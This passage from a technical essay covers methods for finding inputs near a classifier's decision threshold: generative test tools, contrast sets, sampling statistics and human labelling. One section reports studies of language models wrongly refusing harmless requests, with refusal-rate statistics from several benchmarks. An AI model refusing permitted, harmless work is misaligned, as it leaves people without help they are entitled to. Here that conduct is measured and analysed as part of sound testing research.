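If a classifier has few realistic boundary inputs, its confident errors may matter more, and Bayes-TrEx can also look for those. The tester removes a class from the data model, sets the target score for that class to 1, and samples inputs that score highly for it. If the generator never produces examples of the removed class, the classifier is wrong about every sampled input.

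Booth and colleagues did this with scenes that contained only cylinders and cubes. The classifier gave one scene a score of 97.1% for "one sphere". A saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel affects the score, highlighted a small red cylinder. When they removed the cylinder, the score fell to 0.1%. In another scene, which had no cubes, removing a shiny red cylinder lowered the score for "one cube" to 29.0%, so other parts probably contributed too. These removals show that the scores depended on the cylinders, but not whether shape, colour or shine was responsible.

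For digits and clothing, Bayes-TrEx used a GAN trained on every class but one. The classifier mistook some thin eights for ones and some chunky shoes for bags. The method also found errors missing from the test set. None of the 15,000 test scenes led to a confident false report of two cylinders, but Bayes-TrEx generated several that did.

The tester can also add a class that the classifier has never seen. When Booth and colleagues replaced the cubes in their scenes with cones, the classifier gave one scene a score of 98.5% for containing a cube. They also compared two digit classifiers trained on photographs of house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to handwriting with unlabelled examples. Adaptation raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 61% to 71%. But the researchers also hand-labelled 100 generated digits that each classifier had scored highly. The adapted classifier was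 less accurate on its set, at 72% compared with 80% for the other.

Sampling images at a series of scores shows what changes between one class and another. From the digit 8 to the digit 9, the lower loop shrank to a stroke. From T-shirt to trousers, two separate legs were already visible in images that scored 0.9 for T-shirt, and short sleeves remained in most of the series. These images suggest features to test, but they don't show which feature changed the score, because the generator changes several at once.

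### Training a generator to aim at the threshold

Bayes-TrEx leaves the generator as it is and searches for suitable latent vectors. Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *GASTeN*, retrain the generator so that more of its images land near the threshold. They first train an ordinary GAN on two classes, then continue with a loss that has an extra term:

generator loss = GAN loss + α · |score − 0.5|.

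The GAN loss rewards realism, the added term rewards closeness to the threshold, and α sets the balance between them. The trained generator can produce thousands of candidates without running a new chain for each batch. Some of the generated digits and clothes were hard even for people to classify.

However, the goal of generating images near the threshold conflicts with the goal of making them resemble real data. In *GASTeNv2*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues measured this on three classifiers that separate fives from threes. They generated 10,000 images per classifier and counted those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. About 2,620 images fell in this range for the least accurate classifier and about 1,579 for the most accurate. A revised network design raised these counts to 6,756 and 4,595, but for the most accurate classifier it also roughly doubled the FID, from 11.8 to 24.7. A higher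 FID means the generated images resemble real data less closely.

*GASTeNv2* also replaces the distance term with a Gaussian term whose variable part is (score − 0.5)²/(2σ²). This is the negative logarithm of the Bayes-TrEx weight, so both methods penalise distance from the threshold in the same way. A tester can set the tolerance with σ and replace 0.5 with another threshold. For the most accurate classifier, the Gaussian term raised the count to about 5,074 and the FID to 32.8.

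Bayes-TrEx weights each image by how common it is under the data model, whereas GASTeN retrains the generator toward images that satisfy both terms of its loss. So if a third of GASTeN's images are slanted sevens, a tester can't infer that slanted sevens will make up a third of the borderline inputs the classifier receives.

### From thousands of samples to a few prototypes

A person can't inspect thousands of boundary inputs one by one. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, reduce them to a handful of representative images, or prototypes:

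1. Generate 15,000 images with GASTeN and keep those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Take each image's embedding from the classifier's next-to-last layer, compress it to fewer numbers, and group similar embeddings into 3 to 15 clusters.
3. Choose the medoid of each cluster, which is the image with the smallest total distance to the others.
4. Inspect the medoids, along with maps that estimate how each pixel contributed to the score.

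They tried this on five pairs of classes with three classifiers each. The filter in the first step removed 86% of the images on average, and the FID of those that remained was 250 points higher. *GASTeNv2* reports much smaller changes in FID near the threshold, possibly because its generators were trained for longer. The clusters were only moderately distinct, with silhouette scores from 0.26 to 0.52, where 1 means perfectly separated and about 0 means overlapping.

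The clearest clusters came from a classifier that separates sevens from ones. The prototypes differed in slant, but all of them lacked part of the seven's upper stroke. The pixel maps also showed uncertainty in that area, and Gomes and colleagues suggest that the classifier has difficulty learning the stroke. A simpler explanation is that a seven without its upper stroke is close to a one, so a classifier that uses the stroke correctly would also have boundary inputs like these. To tell a weakness from sensible behaviour, a tester would need to know how people label the prototypes.

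Another drawback of clustering on the classifier's own embeddings is that it can hide blind spots. If the classifier ignores a difference between two kinds of image, their embeddings may be nearly identical and end up in the same cluster, where one medoid represents both kinds. Clustering the same images again with embeddings from an unrelated network would be a useful check.

### Mixing two classes in latent space

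More recent methods start from one generated image and move it toward a particular rival class. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such tool, Mimicry. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent vector has a separate part for each layer of the generator. The early layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour.

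Mimicry generates an image of the starting class, finds the class with the second-highest score, and generates an image of that class too. It then mixes the two latent vectors layer by layer, so it can borrow the texture of a truck, for example, while keeping the shape of a car. A search algorithm adjusts the mixing weights to minimise

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the scores of the two classes. A second objective keeps the sets of weights different from one another. The search needs only scores from the classifier, with a budget of 15,000 queries per boundary input.

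The formula is 0 whenever the two scores tie, even if a third class scores higher than both. Weißl and colleagues therefore counted how often the starting class dropped out of the top two. This happened in at most 1% of cases on four datasets of small images and in 7% on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. With Sinvad, an older tool that adds noise to the latent vectors of a VAE, it happened in 59% of the ImageNet cases.

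The images were less convincing on harder datasets. Human assessors recognised some class from the dataset in 96.5% of cases for digits and 71.1% for ImageNet. They recognised one of the two classes that Mimicry had mixed in 88.2% of cases for digits but only 25.2% for ImageNet. So a tie between two class scores is weak evidence that a photograph looks like something between the two classes.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to make the images more realistic by truncation. This moves each latent vector w toward the average vector w̄:

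w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Truncation with ψ = 1 leaves the image unchanged, while lower values give more typical but less varied images. One method truncates the starting image, mixes in a rival class, and uses bisection to find the smallest amount of mixing that changes the classifier's decision. The tests also included an adaptive version that lowers ψ separately for each starting vector, or seed, until the image is acceptable.

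Two people assessed validity by judging whether each of 25 images with a changed decision was still a valid example of its original class. The researchers measured diversity by averaging LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, over all pairs of accepted images. The last column below is the number of seeds tried per accepted image, computed from their counts.

| Dataset | Truncation | Accepted, out of 25 | Diversity | Seeds per accepted image |
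|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 11 | 0.194 | 45.8 |
| Digits | ψ = 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 22.8 |
| Digits | Adaptive | 15 | 0.252 | 10.7 |
| Clothing | None | 23 | 0.240 | 18.7 |
| Clothing | ψ = 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 16.3 |
| Clothing | Adaptive | 22 | 0.214 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 13 | 0.424 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 13 | 0.421 | 19.6 |

Moderate truncation clearly helped with digits but made the images somewhat less diverse. On the other two datasets, the gains in validity were too small to rely on, given only 25 images per setting. The adaptive version needed the fewest seeds for digits and clothing but had little effect on CIFAR-10. An even simpler method skips the mixing and lowers ψ until the decision changes. For clothing, it produced 25 accepted images from only 93 seeds.

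Other researchers have moved from GANs to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the classifier's gradient during these steps to steer the image toward misclassification. The method also tries to keep the image faithful to its intended label, which earlier diffusion methods neglected. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) covers photographs of objects, faces and road scenes. These generators can depict much more than digits and clothes, but testers still have to consider which images they leave out.

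### Gaps in the sample and gaps in the generator

When a method finds no boundary inputs of a certain kind, the classifier may have none, the search may have missed them, or the generator may be unable to produce them. GANs often fail to cover all the variety in their training data, and truncation narrows the range further by design. The diversity figures above don't fully measure this missing variety because they compare accepted images with one another, not with real data.

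A generator can also produce boundary inputs that would not occur in real data. Most of the ambiguous digits from Bayes-TrEx came from the blurry VAE, and some may have close scores because of the blur. The 38 pairs of digits it covered are therefore weak evidence that real handwriting is ambiguous between that many pairs.

A tester can check for some of these problems. They can search for latent vectors that reproduce the few real boundary inputs in the test set. If the generator can't reproduce a real image near the threshold, it will probably miss others like it. The tester can also repeat the search with a different kind of generator, since a gap that appears with both is more likely to come from the classifier. A control classifier like that of Booth and colleagues tests whether the sampler can move through the latent space.

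None of these checks helps if a kind of input is missing from all the data. Weißl and colleagues used generators trained on the same datasets as their classifiers, which is common practice. If those datasets contain no sevens with a crossbar, the classifier may misclassify them, and the generator is unlikely to draw one. The tester then has to add the missing kind deliberately, as Booth and colleagues did with cones, or collect real examples from another source.

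## Sampling sentences and language-model decisions near a threshold

Words can't be changed gradually the way pixels and latent vectors can. A classifier of film reviews may score "The plot is dull" 0.1 for "positive" and "The plot is clever" 0.9, and no sentence lies halfway between them. A tester can mix the embeddings of the two sentences until the score is exactly 0.5, but the resulting point may not correspond to any text.

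Editing word by word is a rough substitute for bisection. If a tester changes one review into another that gets a different decision, one word at a time, at least one edit must flip the decision. The texts just before and after that edit have a boundary distance of one edit, though both scores may be far from the threshold. The intermediate texts are often ungrammatical, so testers usually take samples from real traffic, ask people to write them, substitute words in selected examples, or have a language model write the edits.

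### Texts from real traffic

Real messages are nearly always valid inputs. Suppose a spam filter with a threshold of 0.5 scores a million messages a day. A tester keeps those with logits within 0.2 of zero, which means scores between 0.45 and 0.55. If 0.5% of messages fall in this band, that is 5,000 a day. The tester then removes near-duplicates, since one advertising campaign could fill the band, and draws a random sample for people to label without seeing the scores.

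Real traffic also shows how common boundary inputs are in use, which samples from a retrained generator can't. But the messages don't come in matched pairs, so the tester learns which ones are close to the threshold but still has to edit them to find out which words put them there. The sample also leaves out anything users haven't sent yet, and the messages may contain private information that limits who can label them.

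### Minimal pairs written by people

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made small edits to test examples from ten language datasets, usually to change the correct label. In one example, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that "with" belongs to "demanded" instead of "talks".

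A contrast set is a sample of edited versions x′ of an original text x, with their correct labels y′, whose distance from the original, d(x, x′), is less than a limit ε. Gardner and colleagues let experts on each dataset judge which edits were small but meaningful, rather than defining d by a formula.

The boundary in this definition is the one the task requires, which may differ from the classifier's. The experts wrote their edits without looking at a model's output, so that the sets wouldn't be tailored to one model's mistakes. Both texts in a pair may therefore score far from the threshold. The correct decision changes between the two texts, and the tester scores both to see whether the classifier's decision changes too.

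A film-review classifier based on the language model BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews. It got both the original and the edited version right in 77.8% of cases. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits hadn't made the task much harder. But on the reading dataset Quoref, human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, which may explain part of the model's drop there.

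The grammar results show that testing sentences in pairs can reveal a pattern that separate accuracies don't. A parser tested on 150 pairs like the one about talks was right on 65% of the original sentences and 46% of the edited ones. The percentages work out to 97 correct originals, 69 correct edited sentences and 26 pairs with both correct, so the parser was right about exactly one sentence in 114 pairs. This would happen if it usually attached "with" to the same word regardless of what followed.

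Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand, but parsing edits took about 15 minutes each. A classifier that passes may still fail on edits nobody thought of, so Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power," meaning they can reveal a wrong boundary but can't confirm a correct one.

### Ranking texts by Fisher information

Substituting words automatically takes less human effort, but many substitutions have no effect on the decision. Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, therefore rank texts first by how easily their scores should change. Their measure comes from the Fisher information matrix G. If a text's embedding moves by a small amount η, the classifier's scores change by about

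½ ηᵀGη,

measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores are identical. The largest eigenvalue of G, λmax, gives the rate of change in the most sensitive direction. For two classes with score p and logit z, it works out to

λmax = p(1−p) · ‖∇z‖².

The ranking therefore combines closeness in score with the steepness of the logit. The earlier input with a logit of 4.6 and a gradient of length 46, an estimated 0.1 from the boundary, has a λmax of about 21. The input with a logit of 0.2 and a gradient of length 0.01, an estimated 20 away, has a λmax of 0.000025. In this case the ranking agrees with estimated distance rather than closeness in score.

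Datta and colleagues built a test set by sampling and perturbing high-ranked examples, and the classifiers' accuracy on it fell below 50%. They used several kinds of classifier, including BERT, and five datasets of reviews, news and questions. A later version of the work, *A Geometrical Approach to Finding Difficult Examples in Language* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), reports how often random substitutions flipped a decision. The rate was about 85% for the highest-ranked Yelp reviews and 10% for the lowest-ranked, compared with about 50% and 5% for AG News articles.

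The ranking is less informative between these extremes. In one experiment on 1,000 Yelp reviews, the researchers replaced 10% to 20% of the words at a time with words that had similar embeddings. Across three datasets and three kinds of classifier, the correlation between λmax and the share of successful flips ranged from 0.21 to 0.38, so λmax accounted for at most about 14% of the variation. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, so some of the flipped decisions may have been correct.

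The hand-picked examples are easier to interpret. Changing "favorite" to "preferred", or one actress's name to another's, changed the classifier's decision on a high-ranked review from positive to negative. The classifier still rated a low-ranked review positive after edits gave it a "terrible" cast, "bad" writing and characters that the reviewer "hated". A low λmax can therefore indicate a blind spot, where the classifier ignores changes that matter.

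The 2022 version also searched along the most sensitive direction in the embedding for the smallest move that flipped the decision, but left open how to turn that direction back into a sentence. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) adds the theoretical result that, with M classes, at most M−1 directions have a nonzero eigenvalue, and that near a boundary between two classes the main direction points across it. This supports using λmax to look for sensitive inputs, but the numerical tests used simulated data and handwritten digits, not text.

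A language model can write more natural edits than a word-substitution program, including edits that rearrange a whole sentence. It may also change the tone or length without being asked to, or change which label is correct. A tester should score every edited text on the classifier under test and have people check the labels. For code, a grammar can at least keep every edited program parseable.

### When a language model makes the decision

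Instead of training a classifier, a team can ask a language model, "Is this message spam? Answer yes or no." To get a score, the tester can read the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" and compute P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)), whose logit is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Alternatively, the tester can run the model many times and count how often it answers "yes".

Reading probabilities takes a single query and has no sampling noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it when the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. However, the option with the highest first-token probability doesn't always match the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on multiple-choice survey questions and found that they differed 66.2% of the time for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3% for one with 70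 billion. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, because a model may give C the highest probability and then write that it can't express an opinion. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that where the two disagree, written answers are more robust to changes in the question.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B-it gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 on grade-school maths questions. Yet it solves nearly as many questions when researchers force it to start with a different token. The 0.995 therefore mostly reflects how the model usually begins a response and is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer.

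When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final "yes" also depends on the reasoning in that run. One run might end with a probability of 0.99 for "yes" and the next with 0.99 for "no". The tester then has to run the same input repeatedly and use the share of "yes" answers as the score.

### How many runs a rate needs

If the true rate is p, the standard error of the observed rate over n independent runs is

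√(p(1−p)/n).

It is largest at p = 0.5, where boundary inputs are. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

| Runs | Standard error at a rate of 0.5 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.310 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.098 |
| 384 | 0.026 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The tester needs 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 384 runs, for a margin of 0.05. Measuring the effect of an edit takes more runs, because both the original and the edited text have sampling noise. With 100 runs of each, the margin on the difference is 0.139. A margin of 0.05 on the difference takes about 768 runs of each text.

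A short screening round avoids most of this work. The tester runs every input ten times and drops those that get the same answer each time. An input with a true rate of 0.5 has only a 1 in 512 chance of being dropped. Many inputs that aren't close to the threshold will also survive, including about 65% of those with a true rate of 0.9, so the tester then measures the survivors with fresh runs. Reusing the screening runs would bias the estimates. An input with a true rate of 0.99 survives only if at least one of its ten answers is "no", so the tester would estimate its rate from those runs as 0.9 or lower.

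To estimate an average over many inputs, it is better to add new inputs than to repeat runs on the same ones. In an example by Miller, where the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each input twice cuts the variance of the average by a third. Doubling the number of inputs instead uses the same total number of runs and cuts the variance by half.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are, to reduce noise. At a temperature of 0, a model that would otherwise answer "yes" in a single token with probability 0.51 always answers "yes", just like one with probability 0.99, so the tester can no longer tell which inputs are near the threshold.

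Even a temperature of 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 requests that models are supposed to refuse through four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Another language model labelled the responses. Depending on the model tested, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests. At a temperature of 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Rounding in the graphics hardware probably caused some of these changes, and inconsistent labelling caused others. For one of the four models, the share of requests with a changed label was 32% with one labelling model and 27.3% with another.

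Larsen recommends one to ten runs in most settings. This is enough to find the usual response to a typical request, since most requests get nearly the same response every time, but it is too few near the threshold. If a model refuses a request 55% of the time, there is a 37% chance that fewer than half of 11 runs will be refusals.

### The Decision Potential Surface

A language model that writes freely has far more than two possible answers. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible sequence of tokens as a class. Their decision potential of a prompt x is

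Φ(x) = (ln P(y₁|x) − ln P(y₂|x))²,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable complete answers. It is 0 when they tie, so the decision boundary is the set of prompts with a potential of 0. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the potential is simply the squared logit. A score of 0.62, for example, gives 0.49², or 0.24.

No one can list every possible answer, so Liang and colleagues approximate the potential by sampling K answers and comparing the two most probable ones in the sample. The tester needs the token probabilities of each sampled answer as well as its text. If the sample contains both y₁ and y₂, the result is exact. K = ln(40)/p, or about 3.7/p, is enough for a 95% chance of this, where p is the probability of the less likely of the two answers. Eight samples are enough if each answer has a probability of 0.5, and about 3,700 are enough if each has a probability of 0.001.

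Long answers are difficult to handle because each one has a tiny probability. In the experiments, 10,000 samples kept the error in the potential below 64 with 90% confidence. That is still too coarse for finding ties, because a potential of 64 means a gap of 8 in log-probability, which makes one answer about 3,000 times as probable as the other. For long outputs, Liang and colleagues suggest applying the same formula to only the next token, given the text so far.

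A tie between two complete answers may also be uninteresting, because different sequences can express the same decision, as "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" do. If a model splits its refusals among a hundred wordings but always words its helpful answer the same way, the helpful answer can be the most probable sequence even when the model refuses most of the time. A tester who wants to know where a model starts refusing should group answers by meaning and count them. The decision potential is better suited to short, fixed answers.

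Liang and colleagues also state that changing the temperature does not move the boundary. This is true for a single token, but most software applies the temperature separately at each token, which can change which of two longer answers is more probable. Suppose answer A starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with one of two equally likely tokens, while answer B starts with a token of probability 0.4 and has only one possible continuation. At a temperature of 1, B is more probable, at 0.4 compared with 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, A is more probable, at about 0.35 compared with 0.31.

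### Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

Wrong refusals are a practical case of a decision threshold in a language model. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The request is harmless, but the word "kill" makes it look harmful.

Researchers often test for this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). To build such a set, a writer chooses a feature that might trigger a refusal, such as a violent verb, and uses it in a harmless request. The writer then changes as little as possible to make the request harmful. For example, "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" becomes "How do I kill a person?" The result is a contrast set for refusals, and a model does well only if it answers the harmless request and refuses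 the harmful one.

Testing both harmless and harmful prompts matters because a model's rate of wrong refusals does little to predict how it handles harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, wrong refusals ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Across the models, the correlation between wrong refusals and harmful compliance was −0.03. The model with the most wrong refusals still complied with 11.70% of harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates below 1% for both. Some refusals seemed to depend only on the mention of a group. Llama-3-8B, for instance, refused to respond to a writer who expressed pride in being Jewish.

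Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate a model's ability to tell safe from unsafe requests from its general willingness to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests it refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better separation, while a lower c means more refusals of both kinds, much like a lower threshold.

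They tested 13 models with system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering. The average d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.46 across all eight kinds of prompt. At a d′ of 2.36, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise correct refusals from about 73% to 81% and wrong refusals from 4.2% to 6.9%. A request near the threshold under one system prompt may therefore be well away from it under another, so a tester should keep the system prompt fixed and report it.

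Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the most capable models in their study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, so a single response could change a refusal rate by more than three percentage points. The older test sets may also be too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found the classic ones close to saturated across six models.

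Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, generate harder prompts automatically. A language model rewrites harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious, and a moderation step removes any that remain harmful. The researchers then use the model under test to embed each harmful original and its harmless rewrite. They compare the direction from original to rewrite with the average direction from harmful prompts to harmless prompts that several models refuse, and rank the rewrites by how closely the two directions match. The top 100 for each of 12 topics in seven languages form a test set called MORBench. The table gives refusal rates for the English prompts.

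| Model | All rewritten prompts | MORBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The selection works very well for LLaMA2 and much less well for the other models. It also doesn't establish that the prompts are near the threshold. A refusal rate of 61% could mean that LLaMA2-7B is undecided about most of the prompts, or that it always refuses 61% of them and never refuses the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires running each prompt repeatedly. Some refusals may also be correct if the moderation step missed a harmful prompt.

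The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a judge model a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation. The second step covers hedged answers and refusals that offer a useful alternative. Moving the cutoff from the second step to the third could reclassify many refusals as answers without any change in the model.

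More research has gone into reducing wrong refusals than into explaining them. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods reveal little about why models trained with correct safety labels still refuse harmless requests. A tester could look for where refusals begin by using a series of requests graded by harm instead of pairs. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) has 300 requests on ten topics at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases, for 900 prompts in all. Running every prompt 384 times would take 345,600 responses per model. Screening each prompt with ten runs first would take 9,000 and show which prompts need more runs.

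## Deciding which boundary inputs are errors, and which errors the sample misses

A score near the threshold can be correct. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should score about 0.5 for each, and a classifier that scored it 0.99 for either would be overconfident. Before counting a boundary input as an error, a tester has to find out how people classify it.

Software testers have long faced the same problem with ordinary programs. They look for inputs at which a program's behaviour changes, because programmers often make mistakes there. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) describes an automated search that divides the difference between two outputs by the difference between their inputs and looks for pairs with a high ratio. One example program, which converts a number of bytes into readable text, prints 9,950,001 as "10.0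 MB", and with ordinary rounding 9,949,999 becomes "9.9 MB". The texts differ in length by one character and the inputs by two bytes, so the ratio is 0.5, while for most neighbouring pairs it is 0. But the program has rounded both numbers correctly. Because correct behaviour can also produce a high ratio, the method passes its candidates to a human tester.

*Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) distinguishes the boundary a program has from the one its users expect. The language Julia reports 31 December of the year 252,522,163,911,149 as its largest date. The following day also works, so the stated maximum may be wrong. But Julia also accepts 31 December of the following year and then returns 28 as the day, which looks like a fault in the code. When the two boundaries differ, then, either one may need correcting.

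For a classifier, the actual boundary is where its decision changes, and the expected boundary is where competent people would change their label.

### Getting labels from people who don't see the score

A network has no built-in check that an input belongs to its task. An animal classifier will name an animal when it receives a photograph of a car, as Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out. They also distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look fake and still be recognisable as a dog. A tester can sort boundary inputs as follows:

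1. Hide the score, the decision and, for a generated input, the label of the original. Someone who knows that the classifier chose 9 may start to see a 9.
2. Ask several people which class the input belongs to, with "none of these" as a possible answer.
3. Ask how confident they are, for example from −2 (not at all) to 2 (very).
4. Mix in a few ordinary inputs with obvious answers, and discard the work of anyone who gets those wrong.
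5. Compare the answers with the classifier's decision.

| People's answers | Classifier's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "none of these" | Any | Invalid input |
| Split between classes, or given with low confidence | Any | Shared ambiguity |
| Confident and in agreement | Same as people's | Correct, but close |
| Confident and in agreement | Different from people's | Error |

The "correct, but close" cases are worth re-examining because a harmless edit might reverse the decision, as when the code filter correctly judges an obviously sound function but gives it a score of 0.48. Shared ambiguity can also come from unclear labelling instructions. If three programmers disagree about whether a function is faulty, they may not have been told whether a missing check for empty lists counts as a fault. The tester should then clarify the instructions and ask again.

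Two people per input are too few to detect ambiguity. If people are evenly split between two classes on an image, two of them will agree half the time, and the tester will record the image as clear. Five people would all agree on it only one time in 16.

Studies of test generators often have two people judge whether each input is valid, and drop the inputs on which they disagree. In their 2022 study with 220 assessors, Riccio and Tonella dropped between 24% and 32% of the generated house numbers for this reason, depending on the tool. This can inflate the share of a generator's inputs that count as valid. If two assessors each judge 80% of the images valid, independently of each other, they agree on 68% of the images, and 94% of those count as valid. Dropping disagreements also removes images that a study of boundary inputs should record as ambiguous.

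### A worked case: DeepJanus

In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) introduced DeepJanus, a program that searches for pairs of similar inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary. They then checked how many of the misclassified inputs were valid.

DeepJanus starts with an input that the classifier gets right, makes two copies and alters one of them. For handwritten digits, it first converts the image into smooth curves. Each alteration moves one of the points that define those curves and redraws the digit, which still looks like pen strokes, at least after small alterations.

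The search improves 100 pairs at a time over 4,000 rounds, with two objectives. If m₁ and m₂ are the members of a pair, the first objective is to maximise

f₁ = sparseness − k · distance(m₁, m₂).

The distance is the Euclidean distance between the two images' pixels. Sparseness is the distance from this pair to the most similar pair already saved, and k, which was 0.1 for digits, sets the balance. A high f₁ means that the two images resemble each other but differ from the pairs found so far. The second objective is to minimise

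f₂ = e(m₁) · e(m₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise,

where e is the score of the original's class minus the highest score of any other class. If e is 0.6 for one image and 0.2 for the other, f₂ is 0.12. If an alteration lowers the 0.2 to 0.05, f₂ falls to 0.03. Once the second value turns negative, the pair straddles the boundary and f₂ is −1. It stays at −1 however wrong the second image becomes, so the search gains nothing by pushing on toward confident errors. The members of a saved pair are close to each other in distance, though neither has to score near the threshold.

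Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two digit classifiers with the same design and training data. One had learned at a suitable rate and reached 99.11% accuracy, while the other had learned too slowly and reached 84.34%. They took 90 misclassified digits from each classifier, nine per class, chosen to range from close to a standard printed digit to far from it. Each digit went to one person, who named it and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

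People recognised 69 of the strong classifier's 90 digits (77%) as the original class, and 82 of the weak classifier's 90 (91%). The difference is statistically significant and in the expected direction, since a better classifier should fail mainly on digits that are hard to read. But the strong classifier's boundary still wasn't confined to unreadable images. The share of recognisable digits is also a crude measure of a classifier's quality, because the weak classifier's share was only 14 percentage points higher even though it made almost 18 times as many mistakes on the ordinary test set.

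Some of the 69 may be lucky guesses at ambiguous digits. For the digits that people recognised, average confidence was 1.52 with the weak classifier but 0.46 with the strong one, which is nearer to "borderline" than to "quite confident". If 42 digits were toss-ups between two classes and 48 were clear, people would also give about 21 wrong answers. With one person per image, there is no way to tell how many of the 69 are clear errors.

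Riccio and Tonella also tested two networks that steer a simulated car. DeepJanus altered the shape of the road until the car left its lane. Instead of relying on human judgement, they used a rule to decide which roads were valid. American highway guidelines recommend a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour, so they counted any road with a tighter bend as invalid. For the network trained on varied roads, only 1 of 142 boundary roads was valid, and it exceeded the minimum radius by less than half a foot. For the network trained on a single wavy road, 56 of 229 were valid. The result is clearer than the one for digits, and a written rule always gives the same answer. But the rule covers only one property of the road, and real roads sometimes break the guidelines.

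People could also tell the models apart by comparing their boundary inputs side by side. For each pair of digits, one from each classifier, two people chose the digit that was easier to read. Both chose the weak classifier's digit 77 times and the strong classifier's 4 times, and they disagreed 19 times. When the question was which road would be easier to drive, the counts were 79, 9 and 12. Comparing two inputs may be easier than rating one, so this method is useful for testing which of two models has the more reasonable boundary.

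DLFuzz, an older tool that alters pixels directly, couldn't distinguish the strong digit classifier from the weak one. Riccio and Tonella measured how far each tool's misclassified digits were from a standard printed digit. With DeepJanus, the average distance was 10.60 for the strong classifier and 10.33 for the weak one, a small but consistent difference over ten runs. With DLFuzz, the averages were 9.89 and 9.98, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because a few faint pixel changes can make either network misclassify almost any image, so the distance to those errors is a poor measure of how well the network reads handwriting.

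In the 2022 study, people nonetheless judged all of the DLFuzz digits valid and gave 99% of them the original label. A useful test must be valid, but validity alone doesn't ensure that the test helps answer the tester's question.

### How often generated "failures" are real errors

A test generator usually treats the original label as still correct after it makes small changes to an input, and counts a failure whenever the classifier's decision differs from that label. If the changes turn a 5 into a clear 6 and the classifier labels it 6, the generator counts a correct decision as a failure.

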